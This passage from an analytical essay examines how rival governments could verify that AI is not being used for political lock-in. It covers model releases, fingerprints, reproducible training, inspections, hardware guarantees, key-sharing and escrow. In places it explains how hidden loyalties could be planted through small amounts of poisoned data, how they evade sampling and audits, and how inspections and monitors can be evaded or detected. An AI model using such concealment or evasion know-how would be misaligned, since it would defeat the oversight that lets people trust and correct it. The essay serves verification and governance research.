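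This incentive is limited because a company with a closed model could still sell access to it through apps and programming interfaces, which the draft does not treat as technology exports. The exemption matters most to a company that wants to transfer its technology abroad or install a model on a foreign customer's machines.

The draft also makes it harder to tell whether a release is the developer's signal or the government's. In October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*. If companies must register before they release a leading model, foreigners will see the models that Beijing has allowed companies to release. AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that officials had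 discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exporting the core technologies of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defense, core government affairs or key information infrastructure. Governments rarely publish their military software, so the ban is not evidence of bad intentions. But a state that wanted to lock in its rule would probably use systems of this kind, and foreigners would learn nothing about them from China's commercial releases, however generous.

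### When a developer holds a model back

People have also read withholding a model as a sign of good faith. CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals counts it as one such signal in a case study of how companies develop and release large language models. A company that withholds a model gives up revenue and attention, which a company determined to win a race would be reluctant to do.

Withholding a model and publishing its weights address different fears. A competitor that fears a reckless race may be relieved when a company delays a release. A government that fears a secret lock-in may be alarmed by the same delay, because a company hiding such a plan would also want to keep its most capable model to itself, and would lose less by waiting if it expected the model to bring it power rather than sales. Unless the company shows the unreleased model to someone, outsiders cannot tell whether it is being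 cautious or hoarding the model.

### Publishing enough to repeat the training

A developer could answer doubts about a model's origins by publishing its training data and code along with the weights. A rival could then repeat the training and check whether it produces the same model. Xinhua's list of what Moonshot released with Kimi K3 includes the weights, a technical report and key training infrastructure, but no training data.

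Repeating a whole frontier run would take about as much computing as the original, so a rival would probably repeat only parts of it. Suppose the developer saved the model at regular points that divide the run into 1,000 segments. The rival picks segments at random, retrains each one from its starting point and compares the result with the developer's next saved point. If undisclosed training took place in ten of the segments, repeating 50 would give about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and repeating 250 would give about 94%. The results would rarely match exactly, because different chips round arithmetic differently, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how large a discrepancy to accept.

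If a rival successfully repeats the training run, it confirms that the published data and code produced the published model. But if the data contained examples that taught a loyalty, the repeated run would teach it again, so the rival also has to inspect the data, which is hard at full scale. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters. A random sample of a million documents from a collection of a billion would have only a 22% chance of including any of those 250. An AI system could read the whole collection, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in ten thousand, the 250 would be mixed in with about 100,000 false alarms.

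Publishing the training data and code along with the weights also carries the greatest risk of misuse. Weights alone give people one finished model, but with the data and code they could also learn to make others, perhaps after putting back hazardous material that the developer had filtered out. At the frontier, only organizations with a great deal of computing power could do this. An honest developer would lose more trade secrets, and it may not have the right to publish personal or copyrighted material. A dishonest developer could still train the model privately after the last published point.

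### Fingerprints and confidential examination

Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a model is much less demanding than publishing its weights, and it still ties the developer to that particular model. The fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from the model's file. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A government could publish the fingerprint of the model that handles its army's orders and keep the model secret. If it later let inspectors see the file, they could recompute the string and confirm that nobody had altered or replaced the file since.

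Publishing a fingerprint of the weights creates practically no risk of misuse, because nobody can recover the model from it. But it also proves very little by itself, because a dishonest developer could publish fingerprints for a clean model and a disloyal one, then later reveal only the clean one. Each fingerprint would need a statement of what the model does and when it entered service, and inspectors would need to check on site that the model running was the one named.

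The fingerprint is more useful when the developer keeps a public log of every version and lets the examiners choose which to open. Suppose the log lists 50 versions, five of them disloyal, and examiners open ten at random. They have a 69% chance of opening at least one disloyal version, but they still have to recognize it. If each audit of a disloyal version succeeds 22% of the time, as on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance of exposure is about 20%. If the success rate is 58%, the average for the best tool, the chance of exposure is about 47%, just above the 45% that the cost test required. These estimates assume that the audits succeed or fail independently and that the log is complete, which is the more doubtful assumption.

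Examiners could inspect these versions in confidence, without publication. The honest developer would keep most of its competitive advantage, and criminals would get nothing unless someone leaked or stole the files. Examiners could work through a controlled connection, since the most successful tools in AuditBench needed control of the text but not a copy of the weights. The fingerprint would help them guard against a developer that connected them to a substitute. They could also examine training data and earlier versions that the developer would never publish.

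Thousands of independent researchers can study an open model and return to it years later with better tools, an advantage that confidential examination gives up. A developer could preserve part of this advantage by storing every logged version for later examination. Examiners could also misuse what they learn. A foreign team that saw how a military model responds to unusual inputs might learn how to deceive it, and the owner would have to weigh that risk against any trust gained from the visit.

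Chinese companies' releases show that Beijing has no general objection to foreigners examining Chinese weights. The resistance Chatham House expects would apply to closed commercial models and government systems, and a rival worried about lock-in would most want to see the government systems.

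## What standing inspectors can see, and what access costs

Outside inspectors with standing access could examine government systems that are never published. They have a continuing right to enter facilities, read records and question staff without negotiating each visit. They need to be able to return because a clean result holds only until somebody changes the system. It is also riskier for a government to hide something through many unannounced visits than during a single tour it can prepare for.

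No government is known to have let a rival inspect its AI in this way. But researchers have drawn up fairly detailed plans, and inspectors have decades of experience with missiles and nuclear material.

### How an inspection would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the inspectors' task into four questions. Were the declared models and their outputs produced the way the host says? Do those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties the rules require? Did the known data centers do any undeclared work? Does the host have hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips? If all four answers are satisfactory, the host cannot have broken the rules on a large scale.

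*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who would start by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could start doing this now. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow, while many small sites may be able to train one large model together.

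The chip count limits how much computing the host can have done. For example, ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The host logs what the chips did, and inspectors choose some of the logged jobs to rerun in a data center that both sides trust not to leak. If the log passes these checks and accounts for 7 million chip-hours, a secret project on those chips could have used at most 200,000.

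*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, three based on equipment and three on people.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A chip's own record of its work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
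| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work matches the activity of the chips | Inspectors probably need separate trusted computers to repeat the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Whatever staff know and will report | The accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts can reach | Third parties find the evidence hard to check |

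Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully built. But a faker will cheat where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 90% of lies about declared models but only 20% of hidden data centers, the faker will build a hidden data center and face a 20% risk of exposure.

The verification layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but a determined state could probably evade the equipment until research makes substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states cannot verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then. That is discouraging for a rival worried about lock-in, because a government that wanted to entrench itself would need to control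 its armed forces.

### What the equipment would miss

None of the example rules in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is about lock-in. They cover safety testing, halts to development, disclosure, sharing of benefits, military limits and international norms. The closest is a norm that widely used models should uphold international agreements and individual rights. Lock-in is also not among the goals Scher and Thiergart chose for their analysis, which are locating chips, ruling out large training runs, and making sure that evaluators test the right model.

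Many of the same methods could still support a rule on lock-in if the rule concerned a measurable property of a model. For example, two governments might agree that no model commanding security forces may resist lawful retraining. Inspectors would use the equipment to identify the models in service and then test them. The tests would be less reliable than the identification, since auditors often fail to find a well-concealed aim even when they have access to the model.

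Scale is a more basic difficulty. The survey covers computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and planting a loyalty could take far less. A hundred chips running for one day provide 2,400 chip-hours, or one three-thousandth of the 7.2 million in the example. Inspectors who rely on sampling and approximate measurements would struggle to tell a discrepancy that small from noise. According to the survey, its methods should work for a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily for one about all of it. If about 250 poisoned documents can be enough, they would easily fit in the remaining 10%.

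Chip records and network taps may do better. They might show that a model's weights never leave monitored chips and that inspectors know about every use of the model, however small. This would make it harder to hide a spare copy or retrain the model after the inspectors leave.

Whistleblowers and interviews don't depend on computing. A clerk who filed the order exempting one clause from amendment could report it even if no chip had been used unusually. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten insiders and 63% with a hundred. Reaching the 45% chance of exposure in the cost test takes about sixty insiders, and a project run largely by machines might employ fewer.

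### What inspectors of an institution would read

Because a government can lock in its rule without changing any model, inspectors would also need to see its documents. They might start with the model specification, which sets out how a system should behave and whose instructions take priority. It should cover what happens when two offices give conflicting orders or when a new government inherits the system. A specification that gave priority to a named individual, whatever office that person held, would be an obvious warning sign.

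But a specification is easy to write for show. Authorization records are harder to fake because many people contribute to them over years. They show who approved each change to a system, who can switch it off, and who holds the cryptographic keys that a new version needs before it will run. Suppose the constitution allows the legislature to replace the army's command model, but every update for three years has required a key held only in the president's office. The legislature may then be unable to replace the model in practice. Engineers could tell inspectors whether anyone had ever installed an update without that key.

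Inspectors would then compare the formal amendment rules with what the machines do. The best test might be a drill in which the government lawfully changes a rule and inspectors watch whether its systems follow the change. The inspectors would have to choose the rule, because a government hiding lock-in would choose a harmless one. But an honest government could reasonably refuse to suspend its controls on nuclear weapons, even briefly. The two sides might instead run the drill on an isolated copy of the system, though the copy might detect that it was being tested.

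Inspectors would also find harmless forms of entrenchment. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish certain basic principles, including the protection of human dignity, and few of its neighbors regard this as a threat. Inspectors would have to judge whether people could still replace the officials and machines that enforce such a clause. Reasonable governments could disagree, and a suspicious rival would find much to object to in most constitutions.

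### What engineers had built by late 2026

The equipment has moved from proposals to small prototypes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two. Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips that uses network taps to check work by recomputing it. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the checks. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. Its findings should be more useful than a developer's demonstration, since a rival state would also try to defeat the equipment.

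*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes going further, with a gateway that would fingerprint and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a computing cluster. The host would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The design is schematic and addresses only whether the host did undeclared work, not whether the declared work was allowed.

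Other researchers are trying to recognise what work chips are doing from physical signals, the subject of *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns the electric current that chips draw, and cites recordings from H200 chips in which training is hidden inside declared serving (answering users). This is the right kind of test, because Scher and Thiergart expected that it would be difficult to classify work from measurements such as power use when a well-resourced state was trying to disguise it, although temporary access to the code might help.

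Anthropic has built a prototype called FlashProve that replaces measurement with mathematical proof. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a provider first commits to one model and can then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given response. The proofs have a high overhead, which Pogorelec (2026) puts at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

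Sampling could make the extra computing manageable. If inspectors demanded proofs for one response in a thousand, chosen at random, the provider would need roughly 7 to 10% more computing. If a disloyal substitute model produced 1% of the responses, 300 random proofs would have a 95% chance of covering at least one of the substitute's responses. But if the committed model were itself disloyal, every proof would still succeed.

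*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes spot checks for changes made after the main training run. They use a separate fingerprint for each block of the training job and resemble the checks that published training code would allow. They would be useful to a rival worried about lock-in, since a short round of extra training is a likely way to plant a loyalty in a model, but they would reveal nothing about a job that the provider never recorded.

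These prototypes mostly test whether the host described its declared work accurately. A rack of chips is also much easier to monitor than a data center with a hundred thousand of them, and none of this equipment can find an undeclared building.

### How many visits are enough

If a hidden project is at a declared site and each visit independently has a 10% chance of discovering it, the chance that n visits find it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. But if there is an even chance that the whole project is somewhere the visits cannot find it, the overall chance is half that.

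| Visits | Chance of discovery if the project is at a declared site | Chance if it is equally likely to be elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 23% |
| 12 | 72% | 36% |
| 22 | 90% | 45% |
| 30 | 96% | 48% |

If there is a 50% chance that the project is elsewhere, 12 visits are too few to reach the 45% chance of discovery that the cost test requires, and inspectors need 22. If the chance that it is elsewhere rises to 60%, the chance of discovery can never exceed 40%, however often inspectors visit.

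Adding visits therefore soon becomes less worthwhile than finding some way to detect undeclared sites. Going from 12 visits to 30 raises the chance of detection by 12 percentage points. Keeping 12 visits and adding a whistleblower program with an independent 15% chance of exposing the project, wherever it is, raises it from 36% to about 46% (1 − 0.64 × 0.85). A fairly weak program does nearly as much as 18 extra visits because it can also expose work at undeclared sites.

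Treating inspectors' visits as independent probably overstates how much they find, because a false wall that fools them in January will probably fool them in June. Suppose that half of all hidden projects at declared sites are careless, with a 20% chance of discovery on each visit, and that inspectors never find the other half. The average chance of discovery on the first visit is still 10%, but 12 visits find only 47% of these projects instead of 72%. Changing the methods and the inspectors would help more than repeating the same tour.

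The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of visits. If one visit in a thousand led to a false accusation, 30 visits would give an honest actor a 3% chance of facing one. In the cost test, that is enough to cancel the benefit of taking part.

The timing of visits is harder to settle than their number. Nuclear inspectors can time visits using breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that AI has no equivalent, because nobody can predict well how quickly new abilities will appear. If inspectors come monthly and a lock-in takes three months to complete, they have three visits in which to discover it in time to stop it. That gives a 27% chance of discovery if the project is at a declared site, or 14% if it is equally likely to be at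 a declared site or elsewhere.

### How access can become a threat

Inspectors also learn something on every visit that the host may have good reason to hide. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that this is central to why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting side and still safe for the host.

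The cost test can show how easily that level disappears. Suppose visits are an honest actor's only cost, and a hidden project is equally likely to be at a declared site or elsewhere. As before, trust is worth 5 to an honest actor and 50 to a faker, and concealment costs the faker 3 and exposure 100.

| Cost of each visit to the host | Fewest visits that deter a faker | Most visits an honest actor will accept |
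|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 16 |

A small change in how much a visit gives away can determine whether agreement is possible. There is plenty of room for agreement when the loss is 0.1 per visit, but none when it is 0.3, even if both governments are honest and want a deal.

AI inspections pose two risks to the host. A visitor who learns a training method can copy it, and the host cannot take it back. A list of data centers, with their chip counts and security arrangements, would also help a government choose targets if it were preparing to sabotage them, as supporters of mutual deterrence recommend. Daley adds that better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations but also infer secrets from whatever else they saw. Any remaining doubt would give domestic opponents of an agreement grounds to demand even more access.

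The main technical reply is to use software to inspect. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that two parties can agree on a piece of code, run it on one side's private data, and release only the result. Both can read the code beforehand to confirm that it transmits nothing else, whereas a human inspector remembers whatever else they saw. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each side kept its own data private. This version allows an inspector to hide the test questions from a host that might train its model to pass them.

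The demonstration relied on hardware that can keep a computation secret. Harack thinks confidential computing, the commercial form of this technology, is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models. He would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data center under joint oversight. The host would run its work at home, hand over fingerprints of that work, and then bring the matching data to the neutral site for checking.

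This should considerably reduce the burden of a visit, but it works best for questions that the two sides can specify in advance. Code that checks whether a model passed a particular test will not detect an unexplained cable or an engineer who looks frightened. Governments will also find it hard to write a program that determines who really commands an army. To check for institutional lock-in, somebody probably has to walk around and talk to people, which brings back the old trade-off between what inspectors can see and the burden of giving them access.

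### What missiles and nuclear weapons teach

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent for standing access between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had eliminated 2,692 by 1991. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, later 15 and then 10. After inspectors arrived in the country and named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Both groups monitored what left the gates.

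These arrangements took account of what each side wanted to hide. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors could measure and scan what left the factory, but had no general right to move around inside it. The United States had earlier proposed inspections almost anywhere, but retreated when the Soviet Union under Gorbachev began to accept intrusive checks and American agencies considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States.

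The inspections therefore covered only listed sites, and satellites and spies had to cover the rest. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a banned type that the Soviet Union had supplied. American inspectors had not found them because East German bases were not on the list. Inspection worked well for counting large objects at known places, but the right to inspect expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

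AI lock-in has no physical component that inspectors could measure at a factory gate, as they could a missile's first stage under the INF Treaty. The INF example is therefore more encouraging for counting chips than for verifying loyalties, but it does show that bitter rivals can accept resident inspectors if the limits on access are clear.

South Africa's problem was closer to that of an honest actor, because it had to show that it no longer had nuclear weapons. It had built six bombs and secretly dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President de Klerk revealed the program only in March 1993. His government invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to visit any relevant place it reasonably asked to see. Inspectors questioned staff, visited the abandoned test shafts in the Kalahari desert, and compared the stock of enriched uranium with years of operating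 records from the plant that had produced it.

South Africa had destroyed many of its weapons documents, but the inspectors still found nothing to suggest that it had kept a bomb or hidden any material. They could check because the amount of uranium and power a plant has used limits how much weapons material it can have produced. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that computations leave no comparable physical traces. A government that wanted to repeat South Africa's success with AI would have to create a record by logging its chips' work as they did it. South Africa was also ending apartheid and its border wars, which gave other governments reasons to believe it.

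Iraq had also disarmed, but its most powerful adversary did not believe it. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs under inspection. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared, without inspectors present, and left few usable records. It concealed its past biological weapons program until 1995. When Iraq later said the weapons were gone, it had already lied about its programs and could not show what had happened to the weapons.

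UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before withdrawing in March 2003. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded days later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no stockpiles either, only scattered old munitions.

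Clean inspections can have little effect on an observer who expects inspectors to miss violations. Suppose a government is 90% sure that its rival has hidden weapons and thinks inspectors would miss them 80% of the time. A clean result leaves it about 88% sure (0.72 / 0.82). Historians still argue over how much the evidence about weapons affected Washington's decision to go to war, so better inspections might not have prevented it. But the calculation shows how an honest state can let inspectors into hundreds of sites and barely reduce its rival's suspicion.

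Iraq is also one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The security services that hid weapons from inspectors also protected Saddam Hussein from coups and assassination, so inspections that could expose the weapons could also expose how he was protected. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN mission to eavesdrop on those services. After his capture, Saddam told his American interrogator that he had worried more about showing Iran his weakness than about how Washington would react, so he acted as if he were hiding weapons partly because he had none to deter Iran.

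A new government might discover that its predecessor had trained a secretly loyal AI model, and quietly erase it out of embarrassment. If a rival later learned of the model, the government would struggle to prove it was gone, as Iraq did with the weapons it had secretly destroyed. It would do better to invite inspectors before erasing the model, so they could record its fingerprint and watch the erasure. Amodo is working on memory wipes, which might eventually help show that a particular machine no longer holds a file, though not that every other copy is gone.

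### What Anthropic let METR see

Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This study is the closest thing so far to a deep inspection of an AI developer. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

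The access produced at least one conclusion that the company had not reached. Anthropic had shared a private version of its August risk report with METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have more reason to trust an assessor that sometimes disagrees with the company it assesses. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

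Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, on the grounds that the information could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

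Redaction mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The difference in subject probably explains much of the change, since competitors would like to copy the details of how a company speeds up its research.

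Even a friendly legislature could not get the unredacted report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for it in late November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in September Anthropic had also declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI institute for testing.

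If Anthropic will not show this evidence to a committee in an allied country, it seems very unlikely to show it to the Chinese government. A foreign government would have to rely on METR's word, and it would have no obvious reason to trust an American nonprofit that the company had invited. Both honest and dishonest companies have trade secrets, so the redactions are only weak evidence of whether a company is hiding something else.

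An inspection for lock-in might meet different objections. Evidence about whom a model obeys, or who can replace it, need not reveal how to train a better one, so a company could perhaps release more of this evidence than Anthropic released about its research. Armies would object more strongly, because a record of who can stop a weapons system is useful to an enemy. Before the first visit, the two governments would have to agree on who may read such records and what the inspectors may report when the host withholds them. Otherwise the host would decide both after learning what the inspectors had found.

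## Whether shared control of training infrastructure can replace trust

Under shared control, a government could not use certain chips, keys or data centers without the consent of a rival or a third party. If neither side can entrench itself alone, each has less need to know what the other intends. Inspectors, by contrast, can at best tell a rival what a government has already done with its AI.

In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's model, B tolerated at most a 10% risk of domination. Suppose a completed lock-in would be as bad for B as domination, and B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is planning one. To reassure B with signals alone, A would have to lower that estimate to 10%. But if a shared mechanism would stop 80% of attempts, the risk is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and B can hold back even if it remains just as suspicious of A. Even if B were 90% sure that A was planning a lock-in,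 a mechanism that stopped 89% of attempts would be enough.

Shared control also avoids some weaknesses of penalties. A penalty has to outweigh the prize, which may be impossible if a government believes that its values should rule forever. A chip that won't run stops that government just as it stops an opportunistic one, and it also stops an aggressive government that replaces an honest one. But a government that badly wants the prize will also work hard to get around the mechanism, so the mechanism's design and coverage matter a great deal.

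### Chips that enforce agreed rules

The most ambitious proposal would build the agreed rules into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, adds a second processor to an AI chip and seals both in an enclosure. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the second processor, so it can record what the chip does, sign a statement that outsiders can verify, and encrypt the results for chosen recipients. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret key that the second processor uses for signing. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses in it.

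By itself, this only lets owners prove things about their own work. It becomes shared control when several governments load the processor with rules, such as one that halts any training run above an agreed size unless they have all signed a permit. To keep the rules current, the processor could block the chip unless its owner installed a signed update, for example, every three months.

Each government would also have to trust the chip's designers not to leave themselves a back door. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could exploit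 a back door in its own processor. For the same reason, one bloc's enclosure could be placed inside the other's. The duplication would raise costs, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase in overhead from, say, 5% to 10% would be bearable.

These chips are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Cloud companies' billing records, which show who used how many chips, are currently deployable. On-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations in hardware, requires R&D, meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

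Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. A program that began in April 2026, when the taxonomy appeared, would therefore finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Such rules are practical because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few companies, which may no longer be true by then.

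Existing chips offer a quicker but weaker option. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari argues that even a treaty could rely on chips that can be broken into, as long as they show when someone has done so, much as nuclear inspectors rely on evidence of tampering. This standard may be too low to prevent lock-in, because discovering the tampering later doesn't undo what someone trained on the chip.

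### Who holds the keys

A simpler form of shared control uses operating licenses. Each chip would run only while it had an unexpired license, signed with a cryptographic key, and each bloc could refuse to sign for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less destructive version of MAIM, the scheme of mutual sabotage. They don't expect governments to use the veto regularly. It would mainly give a lagging state leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

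The number of signatures a license requires determines who can block it. If n keys exist and k must sign, anyone holding n − k + 1 keys can block a license. For example, if two rivals hold two keys each and a neutral party holds a fifth, either rival can block a license alone when four signatures are required, but not when three are.

| Signatures required | Who can approve a decision | Who can block one alone |
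|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Both rivals, or either rival with the neutral party | Nobody |
| 4 of 5 | Both rivals | Either rival |
| 5 of 5 | Only all three parties together | Any of the three |

If each rival holds two keys and a neutral party holds one, a threshold of three keys would let a rival that bribed or threatened the neutral party license its own training runs and change the rules for everyone's chips, over the other rival's objections. A threshold of four gives each rival a veto, and the neutral key then matters only when a rival's two keyholders disagree.

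Disagreements between a country's keyholders could help prevent lock-in. If each country gave one key to its executive and one to its legislature, a president who wanted to approve a training run against the legislature's wishes would need both of the other country's keys and the neutral one. But Aarne and Petrie point out that governments would have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc, and a leader attempting lock-in would have more reason than most to do so.

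A veto can also protect a rival that cheats. Suppose one rival secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips. With a threshold of four, it can refuse to sign any change to the rules, so the other side's chips stay restricted while its own are free. With a threshold of three, the other rival and the neutral party could lift the restrictions without its signature.

Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements that only verify behavior would probably be more stable than those that enforce rules through chips. With verification alone, a side that catches the other cheating can abandon the restrictions at once. They make an exception for cases where even a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage, though they think this is not currently very plausible. Lock-in might be a stronger case for enforcement, because someone could plant a loyalty in a day and the other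 side might not discover it for years.

Enforcement is also difficult because a chip can measure a computation but detect little about its purpose. Aarne and Petrie observe that a chip could hardly determine whether a drone it controls is dropping packages or bombs. Determining whether a model is enforcing a lawful order or an unamendable one would be at least as hard.

The keyholders could approve models instead of training runs. FlexHEGs could encrypt a model so that it would run only on specified chips, and the keyholders could sign the fingerprint of each approved version. A government that retrained the model commanding its army would need new signatures before using the new version. This would address hidden loyalties more directly than a limit on computing, provided that the keyholders examined each version well. But it would give a rival a veto over urgent repairs to military software,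 which few armies would accept. Petrie and colleagues add that it would be very difficult to reliably prevent the owner from swapping out a weapon's FlexHEG during a conflict. An approved, obedient model could also enforce an unamendable rule without being retrained.

The two sides would also want different agreements. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer a sovereignty guarantee, a promise that its AI will not threaten other states' security, because it could then keep its lead. A lagging state would do better to demand a veto or a share of the technology while it still has the economic and military strength to bargain. If the necessary chips arrive only in the 2030s, it may have lost that strength by then.

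### Chips in another country as a bond

Shared control can also rely on a deposit. In the AI-chip version of Patell and Guest's escrow, a state would house many chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the state broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An honest state would lose relatively little because it could keep using them, although it would have to worry about spying and about the host inventing a pretext to seize them.

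The first difficulty with an escrow is that an aggressive state can wait for the return date. Remote use eases this difficulty because a state that can use its chips remotely has less need to get them back, so the host could keep them indefinitely. Alternatively, the host could return them a set number of years after the owner reached an agreed level of AI, which would give other states time to catch up or negotiate a new international order.

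The second difficulty is that the deposit has to grow with the value of AI to the owner. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A government deposit of $40 billion worth of chips would equal about a year of spending at that rate. If spending kept quadrupling every year, then after two years the same deposit would equal less than a month of that one company's spending, and the chips would have aged. The parties could instead define the deposit as a share of all the owner's chips, but then the rival would need to know how many chips the owner had.

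The host could guard against the third difficulty, seizure by a dominant owner, by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on another country. The aggressor would then have to strike its victim and the host at the same moment, which is harder than striking the victim alone, though perhaps not much harder for a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

The deposit, like any penalty that depends on exposure, is weak against a hidden lock-in. Keeping chips abroad does impose one physical limit, because the host can cut the connection and stop the government from using them to run its security forces. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the government could keep that many at home.

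### One project for both rivals

The most complete form of sharing would concentrate all frontier AI development in one international project. Aarne and Petrie consider this a significant political demand, but think something close to it could grow out of arrangements for sharing models or vetoing training runs. The project itself would not need FlexHEGs, because both sides would work on the same systems and have no technical secrets to protect from each other. FlexHEGs could help confirm that nobody was developing frontier AI elsewhere.

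A joint project is probably the best protection against a hidden loyalty in a frontier model. A rival's engineers would be present when the staff chose the training data, whereas an outside auditor has to search for a loyalty after training. The project would also serve as a bond, because a country that left would lose the use of any chips the project kept.

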